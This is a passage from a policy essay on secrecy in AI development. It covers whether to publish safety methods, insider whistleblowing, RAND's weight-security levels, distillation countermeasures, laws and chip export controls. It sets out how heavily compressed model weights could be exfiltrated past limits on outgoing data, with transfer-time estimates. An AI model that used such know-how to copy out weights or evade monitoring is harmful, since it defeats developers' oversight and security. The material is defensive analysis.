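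Secrecy can also hide bad motives. Bostrom wrote in 2011 that "secrecy breeds corruption" and quoted Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people with access to secrets gain status and power from them, and so tend to see publication as a threat to national security. An AI company also has a commercial motive for secrecy, since the methods it considers too dangerous to publish may be the ones its competitors most want.

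A safety method also does little good if only its inventor has it. Soares recognised this, and wanted the option of sharing some findings only with other closed research groups, or with projects that were committed to the common good and took security seriously. This works only if the group that builds the first powerful AI is among them. Publishing a method would make it available to careless builders too, but models of shared safety knowledge suggest that a method that only partly solves the problem can make builders more reckless.

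Rivals may assume the worst about a secret project and speed up their own work. Bostrom thinks openness about goals and governance could reduce this risk, particularly alongside arrangements such as joint ventures or owning shares in each other's companies. A project could be open about these things without sharing any code, but rivals would have to believe what it said about its goals.

Ben Goertzel, a founder of OpenCog, thought there were options besides holding AI back and rushing ahead blindly. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), he and his colleague Pitt argued that nobody could guarantee a friendly AGI, but that people could improve the odds. One of their nine proposals was to develop AGI software and the theory of its ethics together. If theory can't settle the safety questions in advance, people need to experiment with early systems, and an open project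 lets many of them take part. This argument is strongest while systems are weak enough to learn from safely, and weaker if people might not recover from the first serious mistake.

### Insiders who talk

A secret project depends on everyone inside it keeping quiet. In 2013, soon after Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies, Joshua Fox proposed using this dependence against dangerous projects. His post *Snowdenizing UFAI* ("unfriendly AI") suggested that researchers pledge to fight unsafe AGI development by protesting internally, working with outside allies or warning the public.

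Fox was more interested in the fear of leaks than in the leaks. After Snowden's leaks, intelligence agencies required two people to be present when anyone opened sensitive files, and probably turned away good candidates whom they now distrusted. He hoped the managers of a secret AI project would become just as suspicious and that this would slow the project down.

Commenters doubted it, arguing that a government could hire people who hadn't signed, which would leave the project with fewer researchers who cared about safety. Fox replied that if only a handful of people could build an AGI and most of them shared the norm, the project couldn't do without them. Another commenter noted that about five million Americans held security clearances, but guessed that there had been only ten or twenty leaks for ethical reasons in two decades. A third thought that exposing a project would make governments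 speed it up and hide it better.

One reader noted that friendly projects have insiders too. Fox thought people should expose unsafe projects and protect safer ones, but employees may misjudge which kind they work for. The pledge avoids some of this problem because it calls for revealing risks, which doesn't require revealing methods. An employee can tell a regulator that a company skipped its safety tests without explaining how it trained the model. But an employee who copies a whole archive to prove this may give a rival the design.

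### One decision worked through

A researcher might find a way to train models to write out their plans in a form that people can reliably check. This would make a system safer by exposing dangerous plans, but also more capable by exposing ordinary mistakes.

Suppose a careful developer has a 70% chance of building the first powerful AI and a careless rival has a 30% chance. The risk of disaster is 10% if the careful developer wins and 50% if the rival does, so the overall risk is 22%. Using the whole method halves the risk of disaster if that developer wins. It also raises the careful developer's chance of winning to 75% if the rival doesn't have it. If both have it, the rival's chance rises to 40% because it has more hardware.

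| Choice | Overall risk if the rival has to use the whole method | Overall risk if the rival can drop the safety part |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the method | 22% | 22% |
| Share it only with the careful developer | 16% | 16% |
| Publish it | 13% | 23% |

With these invented numbers, publication is the best choice if the rival cannot copy the capability without the safety, and the worst if it can. People at the institute disagreed in 2013 about whether a rival could do this. Private sharing is a good compromise even if the method might leak. If the rival can copy the capability alone, private sharing is still better than withholding the method unless the chance of a leak is above about 85%.

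The rival might also discover the useful half without help. If it does so while the researcher is withholding the method, the overall risk rises to 26%, and publishing would lower it to 23%. Shevlane and Dafoe count discovery by a potential misuser as a reason to worry less about publishing, but they reject the excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, because everyone in a field could use it at once. They tell researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

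To decide, the researcher would need to know:

- whether the method still makes a system more capable when someone removes the checking;
- who has the skill and hardware to use it, and how much closer it would bring them to the leader;
- how soon those people would find it for themselves;
- whether careful developers would adopt it, and what it would cost them in speed;
- whether it really makes systems safer, and who could test that without spreading it;
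- what else it might lead to in five or ten years;
- whether a partial release, such as the test results without the code, would give defenders most of the benefit;
- how well the people who receive it privately can keep a secret.

Nobody could answer all of these with confidence, and the question about later discoveries may be unanswerable at the time. The researcher can publish later but can't withdraw the method once it's published, which favours a short delay, as long as somebody uses the time to test the method and find out who would adopt it. A long delay is risky because a careful developer might finish its system without hearing of the method.

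## Protecting weights and access to models

A developer that doesn't publish its work still has to stop other people from taking it. The trained weights are easier to guard than the rest of a modern design because they fill terabytes, they can stay in a few data centres, and staff can use them through software without getting the whole file. Knowledge of how a model works is harder to guard because people all over a company need it, and any of them can remember it.

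Most discussion of how well developers guard their weights uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. They estimated which attackers could carry out each one.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

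RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attacker it should usually stop. RAND's sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same five classes of attacker.

| Level | Attack it should withstand | Largest attack in this class | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
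| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
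| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Storage with no outside network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Stronger security in one place doesn't make up for a gap in another, since a thief needs only one forgotten copy on a badly guarded machine.

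The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for a hardware race, because intelligence agencies work for states that could run a stolen model on many machines. RAND estimates that the leading states can each mount more than 100 operations a year that SL4 should withstand, but only a handful that call for SL5. A project that seemed close to building a powerful friendly AI would be an obvious target for one of those few.

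RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels therefore summarize expert opinion, and nobody has tested them against the attackers they describe.

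### Where the developers stand

The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that the leading companies don't say publicly which level they have reached. The companies' documents describe their goals more clearly than their results.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including early limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic designed the controls to stop criminals and other attackers without state backing. It didn't claim they could stop the most sophisticated insiders or a state programme that specifically targeted the company. That goal falls slightly short of SL3.

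Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. Its February 2025 version recommended roughly SL2 for a model that could give substantial help to someone making weapons of mass destruction, and roughly SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations apply to models that reach those abilities, so they don't show how secure Google's systems are.

Outside assessments suggest that developers cannot yet reach the highest security level, SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already use the kinds of measures found at the lower levels. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national effort to reach SL5, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) provides a first version of its requirements. Recent breaches and accidental exposures at AI companies show that some still make mistakes that SL1 and SL2 should prevent.

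### Why limits on outgoing data help

The size of a model is itself a defence. Someone who has broken into the machines that run it, but can't carry out a disk, must still move an enormous file over the network. The transfer takes

*T* = *M* / (*rC*)

days, where *M* is the size of the weights, *r* is the amount of data that can leave each day without anyone noticing, and *C* is the factor by which the thief can shrink the file first. A developer can lower *r* by letting those machines send out only as much data as customers' answers require.

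Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that the compression factor, *C*, could be much larger than people had assumed. Developers compressing a model for everyday use are limited to a factor of about 4 because it must run efficiently straight away, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues report that this allows compression of 16 to 100 times with little loss, which could cut the transfer time from months to days.

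Their evidence is much better for 16-fold compression than for 100-fold. A model with 1.5 billion weights scored 56.5% on a broad knowledge test before compression and 54.9% after compression and repair, though it had shrunk only about 14 times, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. A model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 10 times, but it received much less repair training. For the highest figures, which come from a model with 70 billion weights, the researchers measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and didn't test how well the model worked afterwards.

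To estimate the effect on theft, Brown and colleagues imagined a model of 3.6 terabytes, about the size they assumed for GPT-4. They assumed compression of 32 times and a 0.1% chance each day that the developer would notice the transfer. Their highest estimates of *r* give these results for two kinds of service:

| What the service sends its users | Time for the full file | Time for the compressed file | Chance of finishing unnoticed, full file | Chance of finishing unnoticed, compressed file |
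|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.2% | 83% |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89% | 99.6% |

In this model, a service that sends only text is almost perfectly safe unless the thief compresses the file, and better monitoring can restore much of that safety. If the developer had a 2% chance of noticing the theft each day, the thief's chance of success with the compressed file would fall from 83% to about 2%. For the service that also sends images, it would still be about 93%, because the transfer would finish before the developer was likely to notice. A limit on outgoing data therefore helps most when the developer is also monitoring for theft.

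RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Brown and colleagues suggest reducing the conflict by keeping the language model on separate machines from those that produce images and sound, so that the machines holding its weights would need to send out only text.

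Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that alter the weights themselves:

- They trained a model so that its weights would be harder to compress. This raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10%.
- They considered changing the weights at regular intervals without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. They found a cheap way around this for a single layer of the network, but recovering a whole model was much harder.
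- They hid a watermark in the weights that recorded where and when each copy was in use. It took a tenth of a second to compute, and they could still read it without errors after ordinary fine-tuning.

They favour the watermark because it needs few resources and works well, although they tested it on only one layer and not against attempts to remove it. A watermark can help a developer find the weakness in its security or sue a thief. It can't prevent theft, and it helps only if somebody can inspect the stolen copy, so it would do little to deter a state that ran the model in its own secret data centre.

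### Hardware that keeps custody of the weights

Limits on outgoing data matter only once a thief can read the weights. Developers can encrypt weights on a disk, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone in full control of that computer can then copy them. With "confidential computing", the processor decrypts the weights inside a protected area that even the computer's administrator can't read. The processor can also prove which software it is running before the weights' owner sends it the decryption key.

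*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a tamper-resistant hardware module designed specifically to hold weights. RAND had suggested something similar, modelled on the devices banks use to protect encryption keys. Users could send questions to the module and receive answers, but no command would make it output the weights.

If this worked, a thief who had taken over the entire network could ask the model questions but couldn't copy it. If the module also blocked changes to the weights, the thief couldn't fine-tune the model either. Such hardware could therefore keep a friendly AI secret and also protect its goals, which training has so far failed to do. But anyone who obtained the keys that let the designers correct their mistakes could also change the goals.

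Nobody can yet rely on such a guarantee. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the right next step, but RAND judged it not ready for production use. In October 2025, researchers with physical access to a machine extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors that support confidential computing, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Gekker and colleagues ranked priorities for AI security with help from more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and the weight module eighth, but confidential computing still needs wider use and the weight module still has to be designed and built. Their paper discloses that several of them work for companies that sell AI security services, though independent reviewers checked it with that in mind.

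### Making distillation harder

A secure module would not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers. The American agencies' September 2026 advisory therefore focuses on who is querying the model and what they receive.

According to Help Net Security, the agencies want developers to verify customers' identities more strictly and to look for accounts whose activity doesn't look human. Signs include nonstop use, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that act together. The agencies also want companies to share these signs, because a campaign spread over several services may look harmless to each company.

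If a developer suspects distillation, it can limit how much reasoning the model shows, vary how the model reaches a correct answer, or make the model's style inconsistent. It can also switch the customer to a weaker model without telling them. The agencies say the developer can secretly alter the answers once it has confirmed the copying. It can also add controlled random noise to all answers, which makes copying harder but the model less accurate for everyone.

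Honest customers can be harmed even without the noise. A business that runs automated agents all night looks much like a copier. Academics also openly use distillation in research, which Toner (2026) says most people regard as legitimate if the academics aren't building a commercial rival. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 1,000 of them belonging to copiers, and its detector catches 90% of the copiers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 copiers and 9,990 honest customers. If the service then secretly gives them all worse answers, more than nine in ten of those affected will be honest customers, who have no way of knowing they should complain.

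Secret changes could also mislead people who test models for safety. An evaluator who unknowingly received a weaker model might conclude that the real one was less dangerous than it is. The agencies recommend that developers tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes, but developers can tell only those they know about.

These measures should make distillation slower and more expensive, and hiding the model's reasoning removes some of the most valuable training material. The measures are unlikely to stop distillation, since the accused companies already get access through resellers and large pools of accounts.

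In the Lawfare article *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) had similar doubts about the White House's April plan. The government promised to share information, help companies coordinate, develop good practices and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. Uren thought these measures were reasonable but too much like those that had failed to stop 20 years of Chinese theft of intellectual property. He expected China's AI companies to do whatever it took to get around them. The September advisory is more specific about technical defences than that plan, but Uren's main complaint was that the plan left out controls on chips.

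### What the law requires

Since August 2025, Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate". An explanatory recital mentions theft and accidental leaks, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets.

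Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and outsiders without state backing. This puts the minimum near RAND's SL3. The duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and it doesn't cover a model less capable than one anybody can already download. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking these parts of the Act.

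American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer. Developers must also report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a thief quietly copied a model and spent a year retraining it, the developer might never have to report the theft. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish their safety plans and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

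In June 2025, members of the House introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which proposed that the NSA write a "playbook" for defending advanced AI from theft. The playbook could help companies defend against attackers they can't study on their own. But it wouldn't require any developer to reach a particular level of security, and no American state requires that either.

### Chips as a limit on the thief

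Export controls on advanced chips limit what a foreign thief can do with a stolen model, though they don't make theft less likely. The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to China and some other countries.

The controls do little to restrict small-scale use. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model like GPT-4 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $1 million would pay for 200 billion tokens, which is plenty for a hacking campaign or for a small group to study and retrain the model. The controls have more effect on a government that wants to run millions of copies at once, or on a company trying to keep up with the model's original developer.

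Some evidence suggests that the shortage is real. Uren reports that DeepSeek released its V4 model late because it first tried, and failed, to train it on Huawei's chips. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training but runs the finished model on Huawei's. DeepSeek itself put V4 about three to six months behind the leading models. Its access to Nvidia chips also shows that the controls are incomplete, since Chinese companies could still use older chips they already had and others that got past the restrictions.

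The American government has also relaxed the rules. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. The deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case. Uren, who considered access to chips America's only structural advantage, called loosening the controls counterproductive.

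Two bills would tighten export controls on chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend the controls to foreigners who rent restricted chips over the internet.

Export controls don't stop an American company, or anyone else who can legally buy the chips, from using a leaked friendly AI design to build an unfriendly one, so "Dr. Amoral" could be a domestic competitor with a very large data centre.

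### Secrets that fit on a few pages

These defences work much less well for algorithmic secrets. Even a careful thief would need 6,000 days to steal the uncompressed weights through the text-only service in the table above, but five pages of notes would take about two seconds at the same rate. Someone who has read the notes can also remember the idea and take it with them when they leave.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied this problem with 20 experts and found that an idea's value has little to do with how hard it is to steal. A large training system may involve tens of thousands of lines of code, which are awkward to steal. But the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the type of network most modern language models use, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

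The experts worried most about people, including former employees, staff who talk too freely at conferences, and employees whom a rival has bribed or planted. A newer risk is that a company's own AI assistant may have access to all its code and could reveal one team's secrets to another. Someone who steals a model's weights can also work out some of the methods that produced them.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means splitting up knowledge so that few people have all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of this too:

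- At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- The third adds formal compartments, separate confidentiality agreements and monitoring of employees' behaviour.
- The fourth brings strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, and reviews of what staff publish or post online.
- At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff may have to live on site.

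The first two levels impose little burden and resemble ordinary good practice. The top two would change researchers' working lives. They would also slow the work, because people often make progress in AI by combining ideas from different areas. They might especially hamper an alignment team, whose members need to understand how the whole system fits together to judge whether it is safe.

| Defence | Against stolen weights | Against leaked algorithmic secrets | Against distillation |
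|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down or expose a large transfer | Almost useless | None |
| Hardware custody | Potentially strong, but immature | Protects what is inside the module, not what staff remember | None |
| Compartments and staff vetting | Help against insiders | The main defence | None |
| Identity checks and altered answers | None | Little | Make copying slower and costlier |
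| Chip export controls | Limit large-scale use and successors | Limit training by foreign recipients | Limit training by foreign copiers |

The last row matters most once an idea has leaked, because the recipient still needs compute to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without enough compute could sell the idea to someone who has it. They cite an estimate that better methods have roughly tripled effective compute each year, which is lower than the sixfold estimate of Ho and colleagues. Suppose the leader has methods three times as efficient as its rival's and four times as many chips, which puts it 12 times ahead. If the methods leak, it is still four times ahead, but only because it has more chips.

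The developers' present defences would therefore do little to protect the Friendly AI of the 2000s, whose builders expected the decisive part to be a theory. Limits on outgoing data would not stop someone from leaking a compact theory of how to make an AI hold any goal reliably.

### Security, power and outside scrutiny

Strict security keeps thieves out, but it also leaves a few people in control of a very powerful system and makes it harder for anyone else to see what they are doing. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights, and some wanted no more than a few dozen. The higher levels of security would probably also require help from the government, which might expect influence over the system in return. Critics of secrecy such as Hibbard would see this concentrated, hidden control as the danger to be prevented.

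Some of the measures would directly discourage whistleblowers. At their fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include checks on what employees publish, surveillance for insider risks, and "canary traps" (false details that show who leaked a document). A company could use all of these to find either a spy or an employee who had told a journalist about skipped safety tests.

Supporters of strict security can reply that a leak would mostly benefit whoever has the most compute, and that a state or company that stole the weights is unlikely to accept more scrutiny than the original developer. They can also point out that good security restrains insiders. If several people must approve any use of the weights, a chief executive can't secretly make a copy and retrain it to obey him.

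Outsiders can also check on a developer without being able to steal its work, as Bostrom proposed. For example, evaluators can question a model while it runs on the developer's own machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from their second level up, and California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

This reply is convincing for weights, because hardly anyone needs a copy of the file to hold a developer to account. It is weaker for methods, because some mistakes are visible only in the details. It also depends on the people who control security giving evaluators access. RAND's security levels measure only how well an organisation keeps attackers out, so a company could reach SL5 without being accountable to anyone.
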